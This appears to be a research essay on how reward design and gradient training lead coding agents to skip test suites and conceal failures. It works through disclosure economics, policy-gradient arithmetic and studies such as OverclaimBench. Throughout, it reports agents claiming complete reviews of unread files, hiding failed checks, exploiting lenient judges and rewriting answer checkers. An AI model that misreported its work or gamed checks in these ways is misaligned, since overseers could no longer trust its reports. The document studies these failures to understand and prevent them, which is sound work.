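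Later summaries disagree about whether testing is free in this model. Two papers closer to the model say it is. Dranove and Jin instead group the model with work in which information about quality is costly to acquire, and give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who could hire a surveyor to look for underground water before selling. If she may keep a bad report to herself, the survey is worth more to her than to society, because she can use a good report and hide a bad one. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, showed that voluntary disclosure therefore leads to too much investigation, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Sellers in his model investigate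 less under this requirement, which is an improvement. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that his result assumes that buyer and seller know equally little at the start and that the seller holds all the bargaining power.

Bar-Gill and Porat drop the assumption of equal knowledge. Their homeowner has lived in the house for ten years and already suspects water. Suppose also that finding the water would allow someone to fix it. Under a duty to disclose, the owners whose houses most need a survey then avoid one, so that buyers cannot tell them from owners of better houses who also have no report. The honest agent is in a similar position, since it expects to lose the most reward by checking when it has most reason to suspect a flaw.

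In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyse firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. In a small example that satisfies their equations, a firm makes a profit of 25 if buyers know its product is harmless, 1 if they know it is dangerous, and 9 if they know only that the two are equally likely.

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests makes 25 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 13. A firm that does not test makes 9, so the test is worth 4.

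Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad news stays silent. Buyers cannot tell it from a firm that never tested, so they trust all silent firms less. If half of all firms test, a third of the silent ones are hiding bad news, and silence earns about 5.4. A firm that tests then earns 25 if the news is good and 5.4 if it is bad, an average of 15.2, which is about 9.8 more than it would earn without testing. A firm whose test costs 6 will therefore run it under the voluntary rule but not under the mandatory one.

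Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that firms always gain more from information when they can keep bad news quiet. They also find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure tells buyers more about what firms have learned, but firms learn less. Firms run more tests under voluntary disclosure, and the extra tests are useful because some bring good news, which the firms then publish.

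### Where the comparison with sellers breaks down

An agent that admits every failure, or that faces a large enough λ, resembles a firm under mandatory disclosure, while an agent that conceals failures resembles a firm that is allowed to keep quiet. The disclosure models support the idea that having to reveal bad news lowers the value of looking for it. But they rest on assumptions that a completion-based reward does not meet, and most of the differences make the agent's case worse.

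The most important difference is that buyers in these models pay less for an untested product than for one with a good test result. In the example above, an untested firm makes 9 and a firm with good news makes 25, so testing is worthwhile even under mandatory disclosure. A grader that rewards claims gives an untested change the full reward, as if every test had passed. Testing therefore can't raise the reward, and bad news removes all of it. If the grader were as sceptical as a sensible buyer and gave an unverified claim only 1 − *p*, skipping would earn 0.5, and an honest agent that checked would earn only 0.02 less, because of the test run.

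Sellers in these models also never lie; they either prove what they know or say nothing. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm can reveal its results credibly, for instance by having a reputable independent body attest to them. An agent has to file a report, and nothing in a completion-based reward stops it from writing something false. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a buyer can ask a silent seller whether it investigated and got bad news. If the seller has to answer truthfully, the right to stay silent is worthless, so a voluntary rule works only if the law lets the seller lie in answer to that question. A company can put the same question to an agent by requiring every report to state whether the full suite ran and what it showed. An agent that would otherwise have left this out would then have to either admit it or lie.

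The benefit of extra testing does not carry over from firms to agents either. When a firm tests because it can hide bad results, buyers still gain from the good results it publishes. But if an agent runs the test suite because it can hide a failure, its report is the same whether the tests pass or fail, so the company learns nothing from it. The company gains only the evidence in the log, and only if someone reads it.

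A disclosure duty is probably easier to enforce with agents than with sellers. It works only if someone can find out what the seller knew, and Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, through subpoenas and testimony under oath. A developer usually has the agent's full log. That makes concealment easier to punish, which also gives agents more reason to keep failures out of the log.

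Requiring the test itself would solve the problem if the authorities knew which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of the brake cables' durability. Likewise, a developer can require an agent to run the payments test suite, but can't require a check that nobody has thought of.

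Polinsky and Shavell also consider strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. The firm still gains from information because it can set a better price. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a correctness-based reward, which doesn't depend on what the agent knew. A penalty for knowingly lying is much closer to a disclosure duty, because the agent can avoid it by not finding out the truth.

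### People who prefer not to know

In the seller models, people care only about money. Experiments on sharing suggest that people avoid information for another reason, which is closer to an agent's trained reluctance to lie. In a dictator game, one participant decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a version with two options. In the baseline, choosers could see what each option would give both people. In other treatments, they could leave the effect of their choice uncertain, either to themselves or to the other person.

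To see how uncertainty might help, suppose one option pays the chooser $6 and the other pays $5. Half the time, the $6 option leaves the other person with $1 and the $5 option leaves them with $5. The rest of the time, the other person's amounts are swapped, so the $6 option is better for both people. The chooser can click a button to find out which case applies. Someone who would give up a dollar to avoid hurting the other person loses 50 cents on average by clicking. Someone who would take the $6 anyway loses nothing. Likewise, the term *p*(1 − *m*) disappears from what an agent loses by checking if the agent would ignore what it found.

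Dana, Weber and Kuang found that people behaved significantly less generously when they could leave the consequences uncertain. They concluded that many of those who chose fairly in the baseline did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, rather than because they wanted a fair outcome.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*, tested whether participants were only managing the impression they made on the experimenters. They repeated the earlier experiment with a double-blind procedure, meant to stop anyone from linking a choice to the person who made it, and with controls for other explanations. People still chose to stay ignorant and behaved less fairly when they could ignore the consequences for others at no loss to themselves. This makes it harder to explain the avoidance as an attempt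 to impress the experimenters, and more likely that people wanted to think well of themselves.

The parallel with agents is limited, because these participants gave up some generosity to keep a good opinion of themselves, and we need not assume that an AI model has any such concern. But for agents as for people, a norm against knowingly doing harm can coexist with a good deal of harm if they can choose what they know.

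### Models offered a choice about looking

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested predictions from the research on human avoidance on four AI models. Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system, such as a financial fraud detector, and could first inspect evidence about its safety. The prompt gave 100 points for a successful deployment, 0 for halting and −150 for a failure after launch. The penalty for failure is an important difference from a completion-based reward, which an undiscovered flaw doesn't reduce.

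In one part of the study, Tafveez varied the points charged for inspecting separately from the obligations that inspecting created. When inspection was free and created no obligation, all four models inspected every time. With a charge of 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. This charge corresponds to raising *k*, although 60 points out of 100 is far more than the 0.02 assumed above.

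Tafveez then made inspection free again but told the models that inspecting would create a duty to deal with any problem, which might delay or cancel the deployment. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still inspected every time, but Sonnet 4.6 fell to 90% and o3 to 40%. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, Sonnet 4.6 rose to 96% and o3 to 86%. For o3 at least, the main deterrent seems to have been the possible loss of the reward rather than the duty itself. This fits the payoff comparison, but o3 is only one of the four models. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had inspected less in them before, so the percentages do not estimate how often these models avoid evidence in general.

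The models were much less sensitive to the chance of a problem. If every overlooked problem led to a failure and every discovered one to a halt, inspecting would gain an average of 150*p* points before the deduction for inspecting, where *p* is the chance of a problem. With a 60-point deduction, a model maximizing its expected score would skip inspection when the chance was 10% and inspect when it was 70%. At every deduction tested, raising the chance from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem had a far larger effect, even though the models' explanations were almost entirely about expected value.

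The study's classifier labelled none of the models' reasons for skipping as strategic ignorance. Tafveez warns against reading much into this, because the classifier gave precedence to expected-value reasoning whenever an explanation contained a comparison, and explanations can leave out what drove a choice. The models also made a single decision after a prompt that spelled out the stakes, and received no training on the outcome. An agent at the end of a long coding task isn't given such a list of payoffs, so any preference for skipping is more likely to come from what earlier training rewarded than from a calculation at the time.

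## Which course gradient training strengthens

If checking lowers the reward at all, skipping the test suite earns slightly more reward than running it and concealing a failure. But training makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in rewarded rollouts, so a course that the agent rarely takes gets little reinforcement, however high its reward. Which habit training strengthens therefore depends heavily on how the agent behaved when training began. A small model with two decisions shows how large this effect is.

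### Two decisions and two pushes

After finishing the rounding change, the agent first decides whether to run the suite, which it skips with probability *s*. If it runs the suite and the tests fail, it faces a second decision, and claims completion anyway with probability *m* or admits the failure. As before, the grader reads only the report and the agent can't repair anything, so the average reward is

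*J* = 1 − (1 − *s*)[*p*(1 − *m*) + *k*]

*Policy gradient* methods adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The model uses its parameters to score each option, and the gap between two options' scores determines their probabilities. This gap is called the *log-odds*. For skipping, it is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which is 0 when *s* is 0.5, about −0.85 when *s* is 0.3 and about −3.9 when *s* is 0.02. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.30 to about 0.32, but raises a probability of 0.020 only to about 0.022.

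Suppose that each decision has its own log-odds, which training can change separately. Differentiating *J* gives the push on each:

push on skipping = *s*(1 − *s*)[*p*(1 − *m*) + *k*]

push on misreporting = *m*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)*p*

The bracket in the first line is the reward the agent loses by checking. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) measures how much the agent varies between skipping and checking. It is zero if the agent always does one or the other, because there are then no rollouts of the other kind to compare with. Misreporting a failure earns 1 more in reward than admitting it, but only in the fraction (1 − *s*)*p* of rollouts where the agent has seen a failure.

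The same form appears in analyses of the algorithms that developers use, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the most common. As Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ReCo*, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It makes a response more likely when this difference, called the *advantage*, is positive. For a choice between two verdicts, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive in *Honesty Is a Race* an expected push of (*n* − 1)*h*(1 − *h*) times the gap in expected reward, where *n* is the group size and *h* is the probability of one of the verdicts.

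When *k* is zero, the ratio of the push on misreporting to the push on skipping is *m*/*s*. The chance of a flaw cancels out, and the more common habit grows faster.

### A batch of 1,000 rollouts

Suppose an agent skips the suite 30% of the time and conceals only 2% of the failures it sees, with *p* at 0.5 and *k* at zero. In a typical batch of 1,000 rollouts, 657 earn the reward, so the average is 0.657.

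| What happened | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the suite, claimed completion | 300 | 1 | +0.343 |
| Ran the suite, tests passed, claimed completion | 350 | 1 | +0.343 |
| Ran the suite, tests failed, claimed completion | 7 | 1 | +0.343 |
| Ran the suite, tests failed, admitted it | 343 | 0 | −0.657 |

Over the whole batch, the push toward skipping is the total advantage of the rollouts that skipped, 300 × 0.343, or 102.9. Only the 350 failed checks contribute to the push toward misreporting. The seven concealed failures add 7 × 0.343 × 0.98, about 2.35. The 343 admissions add 343 × 0.657 × 0.02, about 4.51, because making admission less likely makes concealment more likely. The total is 6.86, a fifteenth of the push toward skipping, which matches the ratio of 0.02 to 0.3.

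If one update adds a thousandth of these amounts to the log-odds, skipping rises from 30% to 32.2% and misreporting from 2% to 2.01%. Skipping reaches 90% after about 35 updates and 99% after about 230, when misreporting is only 2.4%. When skipping reaches 99.99%, misreporting is still only 2.6%. The imbalance reinforces itself because the more often the agent skips the check, the fewer chances it has to see a failure and misreport it.

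Suppose instead that the starting rates are swapped. The scaffolding runs the suite almost automatically, so the agent skips it only 2% of the time, but the agent conceals 30% of failures. With *k* at zero, the results for the two habits swap exactly. The push on misreporting is now 102.9 and the push on skipping is 6.86, and misreporting reaches 99% while skipping reaches 2.4%. With the reward, the work and the chance of a flaw unchanged, training now produces an agent that tests nearly everything and conceals nearly every failure.

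This ratio stays the same if the agent can repair a fixed share of its faults or if hidden tests catch a fixed share of false claims, because either change on its own shrinks both pushes by the same factor. Penalizing claims that contradict the log changes the ratio. With the original starting rates and a deduction λ of 0.6, the push on skipping is 38 times the push on misreporting instead of 15.

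Developers usually train agents to be honest before or alongside training them on tasks, so *m* seems more likely to start below *s*. In that case, the model predicts that unchecked work will spread first. Agents left files unread in the reviews by Smyth and colleagues, which suggests that skipping is common. But those agents had already finished training, so their rates don't show the starting values of *m* and *s*.

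### When the check has a cost

When *k* is above zero, some push toward skipping remains even after the agent has learned to conceal every failure. At that point *m* is 1, the push on misreporting is gone, and the push on skipping has fallen to *s*(1 − *s*)*k*, which is small but positive. The agent therefore keeps learning to avoid the forty-minute run, because the run no longer affects what it reports.

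This can take a long time. In the swapped example with *k* at 0.02, misreporting still reaches 99% after about 230 updates, but skipping doesn't reach 50% until roughly update 2,300. A developer who stopped training in between would have an agent that runs its tests and hides the results, although the same agent would stop testing if training continued indefinitely.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting policy

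Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one they started with. They usually measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the original to choose an action, averaged over the actions the trained model chooses. If an agent that used to conceal 2% of failures now conceals all of them, the divergence at each failed check is ln(50), or about 3.9. The penalty is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, so at β = 0.1 it is about 0.39 of a reward.

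Concealing the failure earns a reward of 1, which outweighs the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a single choice, which multiplies each option's starting probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for a reward of 1 is about 22,000, which raises a 2% chance of misreporting to 99.8%.

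The agent doesn't choose whether its work is flawed, so the same rule can't be applied to whole rollouts for the first decision. Doing so would give a skipping rate of 46%, because it would treat the agent as able to make sound work more likely by preferring rollouts where the tests pass. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a version of the rule that allows for chance events by working backwards from the last decision. A failed check is worth about 0.61, which is the reward for a false claim minus the penalty for having changed so much, and a passed check is worth 1. At *p* = 0.5, running the suite is worth about 0.80, against 1 for skipping it, and the best skipping rate is 75%. At *p* = 0.1, running the suite is worth 0.96 and the best skipping rate is only 39%.

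| β | Misreporting after a failed check | Skipping when *p* = 0.5 | Skipping when *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 41% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 69% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 75% | 39% |

The penalty has no effect until the policy has changed, so the first updates are the same as without it, and skipping still grows faster than concealment at first. But skipping no longer reaches 100%, so the agent still runs the suite in some rollouts, sees failures and is rewarded for concealing them. Concealment hardly changes at the start but eventually becomes the larger source of false reports. When *p* is 0.1 and β is 0.1, the agent ends up concealing a failed check in 6.1% of rollouts, and skipping the check and filing a false report in 3.9%.

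If checking doesn't itself lower the reward, such an agent gains from skipping the check only by avoiding the penalty for lying. This is why it skips more when flaws are common. A penalty intended to preserve an agent's original honesty therefore gives it a reason to avoid situations where honesty would lower its reward.

These figures describe the best policy under each penalty, and a real run may stop well short of it. A weak penalty doesn't necessarily limit skipping either if checking reduces the reward. With *k* at 0.02, *p* at 0.5 and β at 0.01, the best skipping rate is about 96%.

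### How well starting rates predict real training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether how often a model shows a bad habit before training predicts how much the habit grows. They trained a small model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 patterns of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product of the two rates the pattern's *exposure*.

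The model rarely produced these 14 patterns on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce all of them, at different frequencies. It came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in just six. This supports the batch example, in which the grader accepts every claim of completion, so exposure differs only because of how often the agent skips or lies.

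Lyu and colleagues also designed four runs so that the more common pattern had the lower acceptance rate, and in three of them the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training. Once most responses exploit the judge, the group average is high, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above it. An agent that has learned to misreport is in a similar position when *k* is above zero, because skipping is then the only course that scores above its average.

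*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives a reason for caution about predicting when cheating will become common. It recorded 325 training runs in which models could cheat on programming problems, and defined the onset of cheating as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts cheated. Models that cheated more before training sometimes reached onset later. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the size of each update, and it varied by chance between runs with the same settings. Putting easy problems first made cheating worse.

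This means a developer can't use a habit's starting rate to predict when it will take over. It doesn't contradict the *m*/*s* ratio, which compares two habits within one run under the same settings. Real tasks also differ in how likely the work is to be flawed, and an agent may skip checks most often on the tasks where it would have found the fewest flaws. Averaging *s* and *m* across tasks would hide that.

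The result also depends on the update method. The ratio assumes that the same push always changes the log-odds by the same amount. A variant called the *natural gradient* divides each push by how much the agent's choices vary at that decision. In the batch, this turns the pushes into 0.49 for skipping and 1 for misreporting, so the log-odds of misreporting now rise about twice as fast as those of skipping. If training continues to the end with *k* at zero, misreporting approaches 100% and skipping settles at 75%, the same result as under a weak KL penalty. Developers commonly use the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's updates by the size of its recent gradients. This may partly offset a rare habit's disadvantage, although a language model has no separate parameter for each of our two decisions.

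In practice, common behaviours seem to keep an advantage. Park and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on correct solutions that the original model already considered likely. Across five sets of maths problems, a Llama model solved an average of 59.7% at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO, but only 46.2% afterwards. They attribute this partly to common responses appearing repeatedly in each group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) also found that GRPO rarely reinforced improbable correct solutions, but argues that the bias comes from the optimizer because the objective doesn't favour common solutions. Both findings make it less likely that Adam entirely removes the more common habit's advantage.

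### Habits too rare to sample

In the equations, a 2% habit has a small, steady influence, but actual training samples a limited number of rollouts. In the example, seven rollouts in a thousand contain a concealed failure. With groups of eight, about one group in 18 would contain at least one concealed failure, while 94% would contain at least one skipped check. If the agent concealed one failure in 100,000, a developer could run hundreds of batches without producing any lies for training to reward.

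When Lyu and colleagues left out the preliminary teaching, their model produced 5 worthless answers in 76,800 responses in one run and never learned to exploit the judge. Rarity doesn't always protect a model, though. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied two models that could cheat by changing either the tests or the problem itself. The smaller one learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, with a peak rate of about 60%. The larger one learned to cheat only after fine-tuning had introduced it to cheating, and then reached about 96%. The larger model cheated only by rewriting the function that checked its answer, while the smaller one changed the target number. A developer who fine-tunes an agent on old logs that contain a few concealed failures may therefore introduce a habit of concealment that reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

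Penalizing admissions of failure also pushes the agent towards options other than an outright lie. In the two-decision model, all the probability that admission loses goes to misreporting, because that is the only alternative. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes the more general case, in which the update changes the scores of the unchosen options in proportion to their probabilities. So if an agent never writes "all tests pass" after a failure but sometimes writes a vague summary that omits it, penalizing admissions will mostly strengthen the vague summary.

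Suppose a task is so hard that the agent's work is always flawed, and the agent always checks and admits it. Every rollout earns zero reward, so every advantage is zero. As *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes, the reward then produces no change, although a KL penalty may still act. The agent stays honest until a rollout contains a false claim. If one rollout in a group of eight does, the false claim gets an advantage of +0.875 and each admission gets −0.125.

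Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which makes a lone success count for even more. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted bad answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy ones. An agent's rare lies may therefore affect training most on tasks it can't do, even though they have little effect in the average batch.

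### One reward credited to every step

GRPO usually gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, from the first file the agent opens to the last word of its report. In the batch, the command that runs the suite appears in 357 rewarded rollouts and 343 unrewarded ones. The rewarded rollouts contribute 357 × 0.343, or about +122.5, to the command's credit, and the unrewarded ones contribute 343 × (−0.657), or about −225.4. The net credit for running the suite is therefore −102.9, equal in size and opposite in sign to the net credit for skipping it. The command was the same in all 700 of these rollouts, which differed in whether the refund code happened to be sound and in what the agent then wrote.

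Such a scheme strengthens bad steps in rewarded rollouts. As *TRIAGE* (2026) points out, it also penalizes useful steps in failed rollouts. For example, running the suite and finding the refund fault would be penalized if the rollout failed.

A completion-based reward would discourage running the suite even if credit were assigned more precisely, because the agent is not rewarded for what the suite reveals. If the trainer could measure exactly how each decision affected the expected reward, it would find that running the suite lowered that reward by 0.49, since the agent would admit nearly all the failures it found. Crediting every step with the final reward makes this estimate noisier, but on average it points in the same direction.

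Scoring steps can help if the score rewards checking. *PAPO* (2026) compared a maths model trained only on final answers with one whose reasoning was also scored, with higher scores for responses that included verification. On olympiad problems that both solved, the second model explicitly verified its answer in 47.7% of cases and the first in 22.7%. This shows that rewarding checks directly can make them more frequent, but the problems had definite answers that take only a line or two to verify. The result doesn't show that a coding agent would run a forty-minute test.

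### When the two decisions share parameters

So far, learning to skip has changed *m* only by reducing the number of failed checks. But in a language model, the same parameters produce the word "done" after a passed, skipped or failed test, so an update that makes the word more likely in one situation may make it more likely in the others.

Suppose the batch is the same except that, when the agent skips the suite, it admits in one report out of ten that the work is untested. The grader gives those 30 admissions no reward, so training pushes the agent to claim completion after skipping, with a strength of 300 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 27. If half of this push carries over to reports after failed checks, it adds 13.5 to the original 6.86 and roughly triples the push toward misreporting. Most of the push to conceal failures would then come from rollouts in which the agent had not seen any.

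Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover. They asked models whether short programs were correct, and half of the programs were buggy. A model earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", which was not checked, and a larger reward for answering "buggy" and giving an input that made the program fail. Training on the correct programs taught the models to answer "correct", and this spread to the buggy ones. Ten updates into one run, a coding model identified only 26% of the buggy programs, compared with 92% at the same point when the researchers left the correct programs out of training.

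With no correct programs in its training to discourage false bug reports, the model in the second run was calling every correct program buggy by update 30. Spillover can therefore work against a developer in either direction. An agent rewarded too generously for admitting failure might start reporting failures in work that had passed its tests.

In a related task, models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. In some runs, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered as the models settled on the right answer in the cases where the unchecked verdict was true. The spillover faded because those cases no longer produced any disagreement for training to act on. But the honest answer could earn a reward in these experiments. Under a completion-based reward, an admission earns nothing, so nothing pushes the model back toward honesty.

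Bottman and Oblomkov also examined models whose honesty had collapsed. A simple classifier they had fitted to the models' internal activity before training still ranked true cases above false ones in 92% to 99% of pairwise comparisons. Training had changed what the models reported more than what they represented. All their models were small (at most 3.8 billion parameters), and the researchers note that nobody has tested their threshold at larger scale.

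In larger models, skipping and misreporting may also share something broader than a word. Højmark and colleagues changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 model believed about their grader, then gave them a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a task. A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. If training teaches an agent to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, that tendency could produce both skipping and misreporting, and a low starting *m* would offer little protection. The late version's 9% also suggests that the tendency can favour honesty when the agent believes honesty is rewarded.

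The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that good habits may not spread from short tasks to long ones. If developers reward only on short tasks an agent's admission that it is stuck, the agent may learn to admit failure early but never after hours of work. The post presents this as a guess, without direct evidence of how companies build their training tasks. The guess is consistent with the incentives, since admissions on long tasks would still earn no reward and training would keep discouraging them.

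### Training as selection among behaviours

The two-decision model is a case of a more general argument that Redwood Research calls the behavioural selection model. We can think of an untrained agent as a mixture of possible policies, each with some initial weight, and of training as a process that increases the weight of policies that receive more reward. In this model, the result depends on each policy's initial weight and the reward it receives in training, so motives matter only through the behaviour they produce during training.

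Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that in a simple version of this process, where training adjusts only the weights on the policies, every policy that earns less than the maximum reward eventually disappears. They also prove that among policies tied for the maximum, those with more initial weight grow faster. If checking doesn't reduce the reward, always skipping the check and always misreporting its result both earn 1, so whichever starts with more weight grows faster. If checking reduces the reward, only skipping earns the maximum.

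The researchers also fine-tuned a small model to show what such selection leaves undetermined. The model could answer the same multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the prompt had label A and refused when it had label B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B.

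Barzdukas and colleagues made their model artificially simple and don't expect natural failures to look much like it, but the same gap between training and use arises with completion reports. Suppose a company uses an agent from the first batch, which learned to skip 99% of its checks, and adds software that always runs the suite and shows the agent the result. If the two decisions stayed separate in training, the agent will still conceal only 2.4% of the failures it sees. An agent from the second batch, which trained with checks almost automatic, will conceal 99% of them. A company that relied on the false-report rate from the old setup could not have predicted this difference, because the rate was nearly the same for both agents.

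## Evidence that agents leave checks undone

Studies of agents that have already been trained show how often current agents leave work unchecked, and offer some evidence on whether the agents do so to save effort or to avoid a bad result. These studies can't supply the starting rates that the two-decision model requires, which are how often an agent skips checks and how often it conceals failures when training begins. None of the studies in this section varied the reward during training, so their evidence about its effects is indirect.

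### Unread files in reviews described as complete

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark called OverclaimBench to compare what agents read with what they claim to have read. It has five tasks, and each asks for a one-page brief on a collection of files:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a new version of a payments service (221 files)
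- a check of mathematical proofs before sign-off (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)

The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each collection. In the payments service, for example, a function that handles several accounts at once checks permission only for the first. In the planning documents, a backup job fails but reports success.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code. Nothing was broken or missing, and the agents had room to read everything, since even the largest collection filled only 76% of the smallest context window among those eight models.

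Smyth and colleagues used a lenient measure of reading. A file counted as *touched* if any tool's output contained a line found only in that file. A search that returned one such line from a long file was enough, but a file name in a directory listing was not. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

The prompt in those 774 runs asked the agent to describe how it scoped the review. The agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything in 409 runs (52.8%), didn't mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and disclosed it in only 152 (19.6%).

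| Model | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed full coverage | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
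| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, the highest rate of any model. The three GPT-5.6 models had the highest misleading rates, although OpenAI had begun rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks before it released them.

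Agents that had read less than a tenth of a collection claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that had read 99 files out of 100 might have lost count, but that is a less likely explanation for one that had read fewer than ten. Whether an agent claimed a complete review seems to have had little to do with how much it had read, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by indifference to the truth.

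In 409 runs, these agents fabricated checks by claiming to have done steps they had skipped. The figures don't measure how often agents saw a failure and denied it, so they can't be used to estimate *m*, the rate of misreporting. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in their context, compared with 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing. However, the task was to find faults in someone else's files, and an agent could report one and still claim that the review was complete. Agents might be less forthcoming about faults in their own work.

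### What the unread files contained

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that made no such claim but didn't mention that their review was incomplete missed 42.0%. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio doesn't measure how much skipping files increases the share of defects missed on any one task.

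Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, 76.8%, though many of these reviews were of the mathematical proofs, where the errors were harder to find. A company that is told about the gaps at least knows that someone still has to read the remaining files, whereas a company given a false claim of full coverage may release the payments service with the permission fault in it.

Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines.

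### Reviews shared among subagents

A subagent has a separate context, so an agent that delegates can cover more files without filling its own context. Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegating helps by running six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks. They told the agents to use subagents for substantial parts of the work in 600 runs, and to do all of it themselves in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
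|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work but did not make reports on unfinished work more honest. The number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because there were fewer incomplete reviews. Among incomplete reviews, the share with explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share that left the gap out rose from 20% to 44%.

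The two groups of incomplete reviews aren't directly comparable, because delegation turned many reviews that would have been incomplete into complete ones. Those still incomplete may have been the ones whose gaps were hardest for the main agent to notice. A subagent may leave three files unread without mentioning them, and the main agent may then repeat its account with no evidence that files were missed. The researchers compared reports with everything the agent and its subagents had read, so their measure doesn't distinguish such a mistake from a claim the main agent could see was false.

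### Two explanations for the false claims

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. The first, discussed earlier, is that graders reward reports of finished work because they can't tell whether the agent did it. The second is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were so short that agents always did the work they reported, the grader may never have rewarded a false claim. But the training would not have taught the agent whether its goal was to finish the work or to report it finished. The difference would appear only after training, when a company gave the agent a task as long as reading 519 documents.

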